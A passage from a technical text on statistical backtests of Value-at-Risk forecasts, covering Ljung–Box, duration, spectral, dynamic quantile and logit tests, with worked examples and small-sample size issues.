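Another approach is to measure correlation at several distances in time. Under the null hypothesis, violations on one day are uncorrelated with violations $k$ days later, for every $k$. Let $\hat\rho_k$ be the sample correlation between the violation sequence and the same sequence shifted by $k$ days. The Ljung–Box statistic, a standard tool for time series that Berkowitz and colleagues propose for violations, adds the squares of the first $m$ of these autocorrelations:

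$$Q(m) = T(T+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\hat\rho_k^{\,2}}{T-k}.$$

In long records it follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom. With five lags, the 5% cutoff is 11.07. In the table below, A's violations are assumed to lie more than five days apart and more than five days from either end of the record.

| Test | 5% cutoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, independence | 3.84 | 0.20 | 19.05 | 0.20 |
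| Markov, joint | 5.99 | 2.18 | 21.03 | 2.18 |
| Markov with five-day memory, independence | 3.84 | 1.09 | 11.77 | 10.43 |
| Ljung–Box, five lags | 11.07 | 0.54 | 97.5 | 97.9 |

The Ljung–Box test detects the dependence in C as easily as in B, since C's autocorrelation is as strong at a lag of two days as B's is at one. But the chi-squared approximation breaks down when violations are scarce, so values near 98 are not overwhelming evidence. Suppose a 250-day record has two violations, no more than five days apart. Then $Q(5)$ exceeds 60, and the chi-squared p-value is below one in a billion. Yet when a correct model produces two violations in a year, they fall that close together 4% of the time. Berkowitz and colleagues found that the five-lag test rejects correct 1% VaR models too often when it uses chi-squared cutoffs, so its p-values need to be simulated.

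The Ljung–Box test also squares the autocorrelations, so it doesn't distinguish violations that cluster from violations that are spaced unusually far apart. This matters little for a 1% VaR, because isolated violations produce only a tiny negative autocorrelation.

### The time between violations

The dates of the violations carry the same information as the gaps between them. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2004), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, built tests on these gaps, or durations, and so avoided the choice of a number of lags. Let $D$ be the number of days from one violation to the next. Under the null hypothesis $D$ has the same distribution as the wait for the first violation in Kupiec's test for short records:

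$$P(D = d) = (1-p)^{d-1}p.$$

If violations of a 1% VaR are independent and each day has a 1% chance of one, the gaps between violations follow a geometric distribution. The mean gap is 100 days, and about half of all gaps last 69 days or more.

The hazard is the probability of a violation on day $d$ after the last one, given that none has occurred in between. The probability that the gap lasts at least $d$ days is $(1-p)^{d-1}$, so the hazard is

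$$\lambda(d) = \frac{P(D=d)}{P(D \ge d)} = \frac{(1-p)^{d-1}p}{(1-p)^{d-1}} = p.$$

If the forecasts are right, the hazard is flat, so the chance of a violation tomorrow is 1% whether the last one was three days ago or three hundred. When violations cluster, the hazard starts high and falls as the time since the last violation grows, which produces too many very short gaps and too many very long ones. Three of B's four complete gaps (1, 1, 77 and 1 days) last one day, whereas a correct model produces a one-day gap only 1% of the time.

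Christoffersen and Pelletier treated the gap as a continuous quantity. The continuous distribution with a flat hazard is the exponential, and they embedded it in the Weibull family, which has density and hazard

$$f(D) = a^b\, b\, D^{b-1} e^{-(aD)^b}, \qquad \lambda(D) = a^b\, b\, D^{b-1}.$$

When $b = 1$ the hazard is constant at $a$. When $b < 1$ it falls as time passes since the last violation, as it does when violations cluster. A likelihood ratio test of $b = 1$ checks independence, and a test of $b = 1$ and $a = p$ checks coverage as well. The best-fitting $a$ and $b$ have no closed formula, so finding them takes a numerical search.

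The first and last gaps need separate treatment. Record B opens with 100 quiet days before the violation on day 101, and nobody knows how long before day 1 the previous violation fell. The record also ends 69 days after the last violation, before the next one has arrived. Statisticians call such gaps censored. All that the record establishes is that the first gap lasted at least 101 days and the last at least 69, so each contributes the probability of a gap that long, $S(D) = e^{-(aD)^b}$, in place of a density. B's log-likelihood is

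$$\log S(101) + 3\log f(1) + \log f(77) + \log S(69).$$

Dropping the censored gaps would discard 170 of the 250 days. Only one of those 170 days had a violation, so violations would look far more frequent than they were.

The Weibull distribution is awkward for daily data. When $b < 1$, its hazard grows without limit as $D$ approaches zero, so it assigns substantial probability to gaps shorter than a day, which a daily record cannot contain. With $b = 0.5$ and a mean gap of 100 days, 13% of the gaps would be that short. Berkowitz and colleagues therefore keep time in whole days and let the daily probability of a violation vary with the time since the last one, as $\lambda_d = a\,d^{\,b-1}$. The probability of a gap of $d$ days is then $\lambda_d$ times the product of $1 - \lambda_j$ over the earlier days. When $b = 1$, this is exactly the geometric distribution that holds under the null,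 which the continuous test only approximates. Haas, in *Improved duration-based backtesting of value-at-risk*, had already replaced the Weibull with its discrete counterpart, and argued that its parameters are easier to interpret in terms of risk. Both changes raised the power of the test in simulations.

The test in *Backtesting value-at-risk*, by Candelon, Colletaz and colleagues, doesn't require an alternative distribution. It uses a series of polynomials in $D$ whose expected values are all zero if $D$ is geometric, and checks whether their sample averages are close to zero. The first polynomial, $(1 - pD)/\sqrt{1-p}$, averages zero when the mean gap is $1/p$, so it checks coverage. The later ones check the shape of the distribution.

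All these tests ignore the order of the gaps, so they can miss a model that produces several short gaps in a row and then several long ones. Malecka (2021) discusses a test that covers this case with an autoregressive model, in which the expected length of the next gap depends on the lengths of earlier ones.

Ziggel and colleagues use a simpler statistic, the sum of the squared gaps, including the stretches before the first violation and after the last. The sum is smallest when violations are evenly spaced and grows as they bunch together. They designed it for a violation probability that drifts between calm and turbulent periods, which can cluster violations even if each day's outcome is independent of the others. It is much less sensitive to short runs, because the long gaps dominate the sum. Record B's long gaps are not unusual, and its sum is $101^2 + 1 + 1 + 77^2 + 1 + 69^2 = 20{,}894$.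 Five violations placed at random give about 17,900 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4,700, so this test does not reject B.

Duration tests also fail when there are too few violations. One of the four trading desks that Berkowitz and colleagues studied had only one violation in more than 600 days, so they could calculate neither the Weibull nor the geometric test for it.

### Spectral tests

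A spectral test covers every lag at once. The spectrum of a series splits its variance into cycles of different lengths, from two days to the whole record. If violations are uncorrelated at all lags, every cycle contributes equally, so the spectrum is flat and its running total, plotted against frequency, is a straight line. Berkowitz and colleagues apply two measures of departure from that line to the violation sequence. The Cramér–von Mises statistic adds up the squared deviations, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic takes the largest one. Given enough data, both detect linear dependence at any lag, without a choice of $m$ or $k$. In a one-year record of a 1% VaR, however, the spectrum is estimated from two or three violations.

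### Predictability from other information

Every statistic in this section depends only on $I_1, \dots, I_T$, so none of them can detect the lazy forecaster who ignores the coin.

More realistic failures can be nearly as hard to find. Suppose a desk's model ignores the eight central bank meetings held each year. The chance of a violation is 15% on those days and 0.5% on the other 242 trading days. The average rate is close to 1%, and about half of all violations fall on eight days known in advance. But the meetings are some six weeks apart, so the violations rarely come near each other. Tests for clusters would find almost nothing, while a test that included the calendar would have a strong predictor.

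Berkowitz and colleagues tested the VaR forecasts of four real desks. For the second desk, none of their tests rejected the forecasts at the 10% level when they used only that desk's record. A test did reject the forecasts when it used the VaR forecasts of all four desks to predict the second desk's violations.

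## Dynamic specification: the dynamic quantile test and its logit version

A calendar of central bank meetings or another desk's forecasts can predict violations even when past violations cannot. The null hypothesis rules out both kinds of prediction, because it implies that for any variable $Z_{t-1}$ known the day before,

$$E[(I_t - p)\,Z_{t-1}] = 0.$$

A forecast's dynamic specification is correct if this equation holds for every such variable. No test can check all of them, but a regression can check several at once.

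### The regression of Engle and Manganelli

Engle and Manganelli (2004) proposed the dynamic quantile (DQ) test in *CAViaR*, which also introduced the conditional autoregressive value at risk models that give the paper its title. The test works on forecasts from any source, and a regulator needs only the forecasts and the outcomes to run it.

Let $Hit_t = I_t - p$, which is $1-p$ on a day with a violation and $-p$ on any other day. The test regresses it on a constant, its own past values and the current forecast:

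$$Hit_t = \delta_0 + \delta_1 Hit_{t-1} + \dots + \delta_m Hit_{t-m} + \delta_{m+1}\, q_t + u_t.$$

The forecast for day $t$ can be a predictor because the forecaster issues it the evening before. If the forecasts are right, every coefficient is zero, including the constant, because $Hit_t$ already has $p$ subtracted from it.

To build the statistic, put the predictors for each day in a row of a matrix $X$ with $k$ columns, and the values of $Hit_t$ in a vector. The product $X'Hit$ contains one sum per predictor, $\sum_t Z_{t-1}(I_t - p)$, which is the sample version of the moment condition. Under the null hypothesis each sum has expectation zero. Terms from different days are uncorrelated, and each day's $Hit_t$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the variance of the sums is approximately $p(1-p)X'X$. Measuring the sums against that variance gives

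$$DQ = \frac{Hit'X(X'X)^{-1}X'Hit}{p(1-p)}.$$

In long records, $DQ$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, one for each column, including the constant. *2T-POT Hawkes model for left- and right-tail conditional quantile forecasts* (2022) gives $2+J$ degrees of freedom for a test with $J$ lags. Engle and Manganelli used four lags, so their test has six degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 12.59.

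If the constant is the only predictor, the formula reduces to

$$DQ = \frac{(x-Tp)^2}{Tp(1-p)},$$

the square of the score statistic for unconditional coverage. A year with five violations gives 2.53, and so does a year with none, because both counts lie 2.5 away from the expected number. Banks A and B both pass against a cutoff of 3.84.

Adding yesterday's violation as a predictor separates them. The constant and this predictor together divide the 249 usable days into those that follow a violation and those that do not. The statistic is then a sum over the two groups, where a group $g$ with $n_g$ days and $x_g$ violations contributes $(x_g - n_g p)^2/(n_g p(1-p))$.

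| Record | 244 days after no violation | 5 days after a violation | $DQ$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 violations, contributes 2.71 | 0 violations, contributes 0.05 | 2.76 |
| B | 2 violations, contributes 0.08 | 3 violations, contributes 175.8 | 175.9 |

The cutoff with two degrees of freedom is 5.99. Record B's statistic exceeds it because violations occurred on three of five days on which the probability of a violation would be 0.05 each day if the model were correct.

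As with the Ljung–Box test, B's large statistic exaggerates the evidence. A year with only two violations, on neighbouring days, gives a statistic of 49. Under the chi-squared distribution, a value at least that large has a probability of one in 50 billion, but a correct 1% VaR produces at least one pair of violations on neighbouring days in 2.4% of years. The DQ test therefore needs simulated p-values too.

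### Why the forecast is one of the predictors

Engle and Manganelli wanted a test that could reject forecasters like Davis's nonsense forecaster, whose violations are independent and have the correct frequency even though the forecasts contain no information. In their version, the forecaster announces $q_t = K$ with probability $p$ and $q_t = -K$ otherwise, for some very large $K$.

The forecast gives the fraud away, because a violation follows if and only if $q_t = K$. A regression on a constant and $q_t$ therefore fits perfectly, and the statistic becomes

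$$DQ = \frac{Hit'Hit}{p(1-p)} = \frac{x(1-p)}{p} + \frac{(T-x)p}{1-p}.$$

For three violations in 250 days the statistic is 299.5, against a cutoff of 5.99. A test based only on the number of violations gives 0.10. The forecaster avoids rejection only in a year when $q_t$ never equals $K$, because $q_t$ is then constant and cannot predict violations.

Milder errors have a similar effect. For the desk whose profit has a standard deviation of 4.3 million dollars, the correct 1% forecast is −10 million. If a system adds or subtracts 1 million at random, the chance of a violation is 1.8% when the forecast is −9 million and 0.5% when it is −11 million. Any noise in the forecast makes violations more likely when the forecast is too high, which can be detected from the correlation between $q_t$ and $I_t$ but not from past violations.

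Engle and Manganelli applied the test to General Motors, IBM and the S&P 500 share index. They estimated four CAViaR models on 2,892 days of returns and tested the forecasts for the next 500 days, up to April 1999. Two of their 1% forecasts had six violations in those 500 days, against an expected five. The p-value was 0.93 for the General Motors forecast, which came from a model in which the quantile responds to the size of recent returns. It was 0.0035 for the S&P 500 forecast, which came from an "adaptive" model whose forecast responds almost only to whether the last outcome was a violation. They concluded that counting violations may be a very unsatisfactory way to judge a VaR model.

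The p-values overstate the example's support for that conclusion because they come from the chi-squared distribution. When a record has six violations, a single pair within four days of each other adds about 15 to a four-lag statistic, enough to reject at the 5% level. A correct model produces such a pair in about 17% of 500-day records.

### When the same data produced the forecasts

The formula above is for out-of-sample forecasts. Within the estimation sample, fitting the model already constrains the violations. For example, a forecaster who fits a constant 1% quantile to 1,000 days chooses a number that about ten of the daily values fall below. The violation count is then right by construction, so testing it gives no information about the model.

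The same happens with richer models. Engle and Manganelli estimate parameters by minimising the tick loss, whose expected value is smallest at the true quantile. At the minimum, the violations are almost uncorrelated with the derivatives of the forecast with respect to each parameter. Predictors that resemble those derivatives will therefore seem unrelated to the violations, even if the model is wrong.

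Their in-sample test allows for this by changing the matrix in the middle of the formula. Let $\nabla f$ contain the derivatives of the forecasts, and let $H$ be a diagonal matrix with the density of each day's outcome at its quantile. Then

$$DQ_{IS} = \frac{Hit'X(MM')^{-1}X'Hit}{p(1-p)}, \qquad M = X' - X'H\nabla f\,(\nabla f'H\nabla f)^{-1}\nabla f'.$$

Each row of $M$ is a predictor minus the part that the derivatives account for. The degrees of freedom are still the number of predictors. If the tester chooses the derivatives as predictors, $M$ is zero and there is nothing to test. For some of their models the constant and the forecast were too close to this case, so Engle and Manganelli dropped both from the in-sample test and kept only the lags. The correction also requires an estimate of the density in the far tail, where there are few observations.

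In the working paper of the same name, Engle and Manganelli (1999) did not yet have this correction. They wrote that they did not know the correct in-sample distribution and proposed the test as a screening device, conditional on the estimated parameters.

Their IBM results illustrate the difference between the two settings. One model of the 5% quantile had violations on 4.98% of days in the estimation sample and an in-sample p-value of 0.61. Over the next 500 days, it had violations on 7.4% of days and a p-value of 0.007.

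### The logit version

Berkowitz and colleagues kept the idea of the regression but modelled the probability of a violation directly. In their paper the result is called the "CaViaR test", although it does not involve the CAViaR forecasting models. The logit is a standard regression for outcomes that are either 0 or 1. It passes a weighted sum of the predictors through the function $\Lambda(u) = e^u/(1+e^u)$, which turns any number into a probability. Their version has one lag:

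$$P(I_t = 1 \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}) = \Lambda(c + \beta_1 I_{t-1} + \beta_2 q_t).$$

The test has four steps.

1. For each day from 2 to $T$, record $I_t$, $I_{t-1}$ and $q_t$.
2. Find the values of $c$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ that maximise the log-likelihood, the sum of $\log\Lambda(\cdot)$ over days with a violation and of $\log(1-\Lambda(\cdot))$ over the rest. There is no closed formula, but standard software does the search.
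3. Calculate the log-likelihood under the null hypothesis, which is that $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$ and $e^c/(1+e^c) = p$. For a 1% forecast this means $c = \log(0.01/0.99) = -4.60$.
4. Double the difference between the two log-likelihoods.

The null hypothesis fixes three parameters, so the statistic has three degrees of freedom and a 5% cutoff of 7.81. In practice, Berkowitz and colleagues simulate the p-value instead of relying on that cutoff. *Semiparametric Conditional Quantile Models for Financial Returns and Realized Volatility* (2013) follows their approach.

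Without the forecast, the logit test is exactly Christoffersen's joint test. The model then has two parameters, and each pair of values corresponds to one pair of Markov probabilities:

$$\pi_{01} = \Lambda(c), \qquad \pi_{11} = \Lambda(c+\beta_1).$$

The null hypothesis, $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\Lambda(c) = p$, is the same as $\pi_{01} = \pi_{11} = p$, so this test and Christoffersen's joint test compare the same two likelihoods and give the same statistic. For record B, the best fit is $c = -4.80$ and $\beta_1 = 5.20$, which reproduces $\pi_{01} = 0.8\%$ and $\pi_{11} = 60\%$. The log-likelihood is −14.96, against −25.48 under the null hypothesis, and twice the difference is 21.03. For record A, the best log-likelihood is −24.39 and the statistic is 2.18.

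Once $q_t$ enters, the equivalence ends, because the chance of a violation can then take a different value every day.

### Whether the test needs a logit

Berkowitz and colleagues give a technical reason for using the logit. The variance of an outcome that can only be 0 or 1 depends on its probability, so the errors of a linear regression have unequal variances and ordinary least squares gives misleading standard errors. In record B, the fitted probabilities of 0.8% and 60% imply variances of 0.008 and 0.24, a thirtyfold difference.

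Unequal variances can arise when the forecasts are wrong, but the test relies on the distribution of its statistic when they are right. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of a violation is $p$ every day, so the variance is always $p(1-p)$, which the tester knows without estimating anything. Engle and Manganelli's formula has this quantity in its denominator. Unequal variances would matter for a confidence interval for a slope after the test had rejected.

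With the same predictors, the linear DQ statistic is the statistic of the logit model's score test, which measures how steeply the likelihood rises at the null. The derivative of the logit log-likelihood with respect to the coefficients is $\sum_t x_t(I_t - \Lambda_t)$, where $x_t$ is the row of predictors and $\Lambda_t$ the fitted probability. Under the null hypothesis, this derivative is $X'Hit$, and its variance is $p(1-p)X'X$. The choice between the linear and logit tests is therefore one between a score test and a likelihood ratio test.

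The choice matters in short records. The likelihood ratio grows much more slowly when a violation occurs on a day that had almost no chance of one, so B's statistic is 21 rather than 176. The chi-squared p-value for 21.03 is one in 37,000, which is far more believable than the $10^{-38}$ for 176.

The logit also keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1, whereas a linear regression on a variable such as $q_t$ can predict a negative probability. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Pham (2012), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk: From Dynamic Quantile to Dynamic Binary Tests*, include this among their objections to the linear model, but they accept that a tester can still use a linear regression to check whether the slopes are zero.

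### Records without violations, and perfect separation

A correct 1% VaR has no violations in 8.1% of years. The columns of lagged violations then contain only zeros, so $X'X$ has no inverse and the software may report an error. Dumitrescu and colleagues classify the DQ and Markov tests as not feasible for such records.

Both statistics still have a sensible value when there are no violations. In that case $Hit_t$ equals $-p$ every day, so the constant alone fits it perfectly, and the linear statistic is $Tp/(1-p)$ whatever other predictors the tester adds. For a 250-day record this is 2.53, so a year without violations passes. In the logit, the likelihood rises towards 1 as $c$ goes to minus infinity, and the statistic approaches $-2n\log(1-p)$, where $n$ is the number of usable days. For 249 days this is 5.0, below the cutoff of 7.81. Kupiec's test rejects the same year because its statistic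 is nearly the same but its cutoff is 3.84.

Perfect separation is a related problem. It occurs when some combination of the predictors divides the days with violations from the days without. The fraudulent forecaster is the clearest case, since $q_t = K$ on every day with a violation and $-K$ on all others. The larger the slope on $q_t$, the better the fit, so no finite slope is best, and the search for one may stop with a warning or a meaningless value. The likelihood nevertheless has a limit, which is 1. For three violations in 250 days, the likelihood ratio approaches

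$$-2\,[\,3\log 0.01 + 247\log 0.99\,] = 32.6.$$

A tester who discards the record because the software did not converge would discard the strongest evidence available against the forecaster.

A partial version of the problem occurs in nearly every one-year record from a correct 1% model, because consecutive violations are so rare. In record A, for example, no violation directly follows another, so the fitted $\pi_{11}$ is zero and the estimate of $\beta_1$ diverges to minus infinity. The likelihood ratio is unaffected and equals 2.18, but the reported slope and standard error are enormous in magnitude and meaningless.

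### Earlier tests as choices of predictors

Most of the tests of coverage and independence fit into the same regression and differ in what they put in it.

| Predictors besides the constant | Corresponding test | Degrees of freedom | 5% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kupiec | 1 | 3.84 |
| $I_{t-1}$ | Christoffersen, joint | 2 | 5.99 |
| Whether any violation occurred in the last $k$ days | Pajhede, joint | 2 | 5.99 |
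| $I_{t-1}$ and $q_t$ | Berkowitz and colleagues, logit DQ | 3 | 7.81 |
| Four lagged violations and $q_t$ | Engle and Manganelli | 6 | 12.59 |

For the first three rows, the logit likelihood ratio equals the earlier statistic if both use the same days. To test independence alone, the tester leaves $c$ free and sets only the slopes to zero, which removes one degree of freedom. The Ljung–Box test is close to a regression on $m$ lagged violations with a free constant. Duration tests fit less neatly because the time since the last violation would have to enter through a nonlinear function.

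Another likelihood ratio test, also named after Berkowitz, is easy to confuse with the logit DQ test. It comes from a 2001 paper by Jeremy Berkowitz alone and evaluates density forecasts, which are forecasts of the whole distribution of the outcome. The forecaster's distribution function converts each outcome into a probability, which the inverse of the standard normal distribution function converts into a normal score. If the forecasts are right, the scores are standard normal. As Kratz and colleagues describe it, the tail version fits a truncated normal distribution to the scores beyond a threshold and tests whether the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, which gives two degrees of freedom. *Illiquidity at Risk* (2026) uses it under the name "Berkowitz test" for forecasts of how illiquid a market will become.

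The two tests need different data and detect different faults. Suppose two losses exceed the 1% VaR, and the bank's model gave a probability of 0.8% to a loss at least as large as the first and 0.001% to a loss at least as large as the second. Their normal scores are −2.4 and −4.3, so the density test treats the second loss as much stronger evidence against the model, while the DQ test records both as 1. The tail version of the density test contains no lagged variables, so it is not designed to detect violations that could have been predicted from the calendar or the previous day's result. It also needs the model's probabilities for losses beyond the VaR, so a bank that reports only its VaR cannot run it.

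### Lags

There is no agreed number of lags. Berkowitz and colleagues used one, Engle and Manganelli four, *Quantile Convolutional Neural Networks for Value at Risk Forecasting* (2019) three, and *A computationally efficient multivariate volatility model for many assets* (2024) four. The p-values in these papers therefore come from tests of slightly different hypotheses, even though all the tests are called the dynamic quantile test.

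The linear statistic can depend heavily on the choice of lag. In record C, violations recur two days apart. Its statistic is 2.76 with a one-day lag, the same as for record A, but 176 with a two-day lag instead.

Including every plausible lag can weaken the test, because each one raises the cutoff. In a year with seven violations, none of them close together, the constant alone gives a statistic of 8.2, above its cutoff of 3.84. Adding four lags and a forecast that doesn't help predict violations would raise the statistic by perhaps one or two points, but the cutoff would rise to 12.59, so the larger test would not reject the model. With one year of data, a tester may do better with Pajhede's single indicator than with several separate lags.

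### Other variables

The forecast is a useful predictor only if it moves. The lazy forecaster announces the same value every day, so $q_t$ is a multiple of the constant and adds no information. The tester has to supply the volatility. Suppose that 1,000 days contain ten violations, all of them on the 500 high-volatility days. A regression on a constant and an indicator for high volatility gives

$$\frac{(10-5)^2}{500 \times 0.0099} + \frac{(0-5)^2}{500 \times 0.0099} = 10.1,$$

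which exceeds 5.99. A one-year record with three violations, all on high-volatility days, gives only 3.7. The right variable makes the fault detectable, but it still takes more than a year of data.

In real markets, the closest equivalent to the coin is a measure of volatility that the forecaster may have neglected. Engle and Manganelli suggest rolling standard deviations or the estimate from a GARCH model, a standard model where tomorrow's variance depends on today's variance and squared return. Dumitrescu and colleagues mention past returns, their squares and implied volatility, which is calculated from option prices. The best-known measure of implied volatility is the VIX index, based on S&P 500 options. It is a natural choice for a desk that trades US shares because its value is publicly available the evening before.

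Calendar variables can give the test even more power. The desk discussed earlier, whose model ignores central bank meetings, has a 15% chance of a violation on each of eight meeting days a year, or 32 days over four years. The chance of two or more violations on those days is 96%, compared with 4% if the model were correct.

Engle and Manganelli's working paper adds an indicator for each calendar year but one, to test whether each year has the expected number of violations. Suppose four years of 250 days have 0, 0, 10 and 0 violations. The total of 10 is exactly the expected number for a 1% VaR, so Kupiec's statistic is zero. With the yearly indicators, the DQ statistic is the sum of the four yearly statistics, $3 \times 2.53 + 22.7 = 30.3$, against a cutoff of 9.49. The errors of the five US banks around the financial crisis followed this pattern.

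When a bank has several desks, the regression for one desk can also use data from the others as predictors. These can be the other desks' VaR forecasts, as in the test that rejected the second desk's model, or their profits and losses. If another desk's forecast jumps before this desk has a violation, the bank had information that this desk's model did not use. Berkowitz and colleagues also considered pooling the desks' violation sequences into one record, but that requires the desks to be independent of each other, which they thought unrealistic and which the regression does not assume.

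The freedom to choose variables is also a weakness, because a tester who tries enough of them will find one that predicts past violations by chance. The tester should therefore choose the variables before looking at the record of violations.

### Dynamic binary models

Lags raise the cost of a test because each needs its own coefficient. Dumitrescu and colleagues borrowed a more economical form from models that warn of financial crises. The probability of a violation is $\Lambda(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is a running score that depends on its own previous value:

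$$s_t = c + \beta s_{t-1} + \delta I_{t-1} + \psi\, q_{t-1}.$$

Substituting the equation into itself shows what $\beta$ does. Leaving out the forecast, the score is

$$s_t = \frac{c}{1-\beta} + \delta\,(I_{t-1} + \beta I_{t-2} + \beta^2 I_{t-3} + \dots),$$

so that every past violation counts, with a weight that fades over time. If $\beta = 0.9$, the weight halves in six or seven days. Two coefficients thus cover a cluster of any length, and the tester does not have to pick the lag at which record C's violations recur.

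They propose seven versions of the model, with different combinations of past violations and past VaR. The test is a likelihood ratio test of the hypothesis that every coefficient except $c$ is zero and $\Lambda(c) = p$. They simulated 5% forecasts, with returns from a volatility model and VaR from Historical Simulation. In these simulations, the version with the previous score and the previous VaR had the highest power of all the tests they compared, including the linear DQ tests and the Markov test.

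The method has two difficulties in small samples, the first of which concerns the null distribution. If $\delta$ and $\psi$ are zero, the score settles at $c/(1-\beta)$, and many combinations of $c$ and $\beta$ produce the same constant probability. The data then cannot determine $\beta$, but the chi-squared approximation assumes they can. Simulated p-values avoid this problem.

The other difficulty is perfect separation. Past scores and past violations are strongly correlated, and together they often separate violations from non-violations completely, so the estimation fails. Only the simplest version, with a constant and the previous score, was always feasible in their simulations. But that version has no data on the right-hand side, so its score follows a fixed path from its starting value. It can detect a wrong violation rate or a drift early in the record, but not clusters.

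### Violations that a straight line misses

Each of these regressions tests for a relationship of a particular shape. Suppose a model ignores the rise in volatility that follows any large gain or loss. The chance of a violation is 3% on the 10% of days that follow a large loss, 3% on the 10% that follow an equally large gain, and 0.5% on the other 80%, so the average is exactly 1%. If gains and losses are symmetric, the correlation between violations and the previous day's return is zero, because the two extremes cancel. A DQ test with yesterday's return as a predictor would not detect the problem however long the record, but one with the squared return would.

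Horvath, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A consistent specification test for dynamic quantile models*, remove the need to guess the shape. For a chosen variable or set of variables $X_{t-1}$, the null hypothesis implies that

$$h(x) = E[I_t - p \mid X_{t-1} = x] = 0 \quad \text{for every value } x.$$

The test estimates the whole function $h$ by regressing $I_t - p$ on a series of polynomials in $X_{t-1}$, with more terms as the sample grows. The test statistic is the largest absolute ratio of the estimate to its standard error over all $x$. In the example, the estimated curve would be high at both ends and low in the middle, and with enough data the ratio would be large at the ends.

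The test is consistent, meaning its power approaches 100% as the record grows, whatever the shape of $h$. The Markov and DQ tests check a fixed number of averages, so there are always shapes they cannot detect.

Critical values based on the normal approximation work badly in the tails. In simulations with 2,000 days, about eight trading years, the test rejected a correct model of the 99% quantile of losses 33.6% of the time at the 5% level. Horvath and colleagues therefore use a bootstrap. They draw days at random from the record, with replacement, and re-estimate the curve on each resampled record. They then measure its distance from the original curve, take the largest ratio from each resampled record, and use the 95th percentile of these ratios as the cutoff. Resampling individual days is valid because the deviations $I_t - p$ are unpredictable under the null hypothesis. With the bootstrap,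 the test rejected the correct model 3.4% of the time.

They then simulated losses with far more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce and with volatility that responds differently to gains and losses, and fitted a normal GARCH model, which has neither feature. The bootstrap test rejected the model's 95% quantile in 96.9% of the simulations and its 99% quantile in 72.8%. Even with a severe misspecification and a long record, the test missed the faulty 99% quantile in over a quarter of the simulations, so it is unlikely to find subtler faults in a 1% VaR within a year or two.

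The guarantee also covers only the variables in $X_{t-1}$, so a test based on past returns will never detect the lazy forecaster. Each extra variable multiplies the number of polynomial terms, which must be estimated from a handful of violations.

Horvath and colleagues applied the test, company by company, to a published model of the weekly losses of 1,823 US financial companies between 1971 and 2013. The model predicts each company's 95% quantile from seven market variables, including the volatility of share prices. The test checked the model against three indexes of economic uncertainty that it leaves out. Depending on the index and the number of polynomial terms, the test rejected the model for between 15.7% and 20.6% of the companies. It would reject a correct model for about 5%.

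## Monte Carlo p-values for small samples

Chi-squared cutoffs are reliable only for long records, and one year of correct 1% forecasts gives about 2.5 violations. With so few, a tester can get a reliable p-value by simulating many records in which the null hypothesis is true and ranking the observed statistic among them. Dufour (2006), in *Monte Carlo tests with nuisance parameters*, showed how to do the ranking so that the test rejects a correct model no more often than its stated level, however short the record.

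### Why the chi-squared values fail

A common rule of thumb for chi-squared tests on counts is that every category should have an expected count of at least five. The rarest category in the Markov test and the one-lag DQ test is a violation that directly follows another. Under a correct 1% VaR, this has probability 0.0001 per day, so its expected count is 0.025 in a year and reaches five only after 50,000 days, or 200 years. For a 5% VaR, it reaches five after 2,000 days, or eight years.

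The linear DQ statistic is affected most, because it divides by the very small variance that the null hypothesis implies for that category. The table gives its value for a 250-day record in which one pair of violations falls on consecutive days, using one lag and no forecast among the predictors.

| Violations in the year | Linear DQ statistic | Chi-squared p-value | True probability of a value at least as large |
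|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.4 | 1 in 50 billion | 0.26% |
| 3 | 31.8 | 1 in 8 million | 0.8% |
| 4 | 23.4 | 1 in 120,000 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 19.2 | 1 in 15,000 | 2.0% |

A correct model produces such a pair in 2.4% of years, and the test then rejects at every conventional level, so its size barely depends on the level the tester chooses. With chi-squared cutoffs, the test rejects a correct model in 3.6% of years at the 5% level, 2.7% at the 1% level and 2.5% at the 0.1% level. The test is slightly too lenient at the 5% level, but a tester who reports a p-value of one in 8 million as overwhelming evidence understates the true p-value by a factor of more than 50,000.

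### The size study

Berkowitz and colleagues measured the size of nine tests by simulation. For each coverage level and record length, they generated 10,000 records of independent violations with the stated probability, so the null hypothesis was true. They then counted how often each test rejected at the nominal 10% level with its large-sample cutoff. The logit DQ test also needs forecasts, which they took from a GARCH model whose random shocks were independent of the violations. The table reports the rejection rates for eight of the tests. An accurate test would reject in 10% of the records, plus or minus about half a percentage point of simulation noise.

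| Test | 1% VaR, 250 days | 1% VaR, 1,000 days | 5% VaR, 250 days | 5% VaR, 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kupiec | 12.2% | 11.7% | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| Markov, joint | 5.0% | 7.6% | 12.8% | 20.9% |
| Ljung–Box, five lags | 10.0% | 14.7% | 10.8% | 9.7% |
| Weibull durations | 11.0% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 14.2% |
| Geometric durations | 53.1% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Logit DQ | 4.6% | 6.7% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
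| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 3.9% | 9.4% | 10.2% | 9.5% |
| Cramér–von Mises | 5.2% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 9.5% |

The geometric test rejects more than half of all correct 1% models on a year of data, because it fits two parameters to the gaps between violations and a typical year has only one or two complete gaps. The logit DQ test's cutoff is too high for a year of 1% forecasts, so it rejects correct models half as often as it should and loses power against faulty ones. The Ljung–Box test's size matches the nominal 10% at 250 days only by coincidence, since it is 13.4% at 500 days and 16.5% at 750.

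At 5% coverage a year contains about 12.5 violations, and most of the tests come close to their nominal size. The Markov test rejects correct models too often, and the problem grows with more data, with the rejection rate reaching 20.9% at 1,000 days. About 9% of correct 1,000-day records contain no violations on consecutive days. With some 50 violations, having no such pair adds about 5 to the likelihood ratio, which exceeds the 10% cutoff of 4.61. The test therefore rejects these correct models because their violations are too spread out, much as Kupiec's test rejects years without violations.

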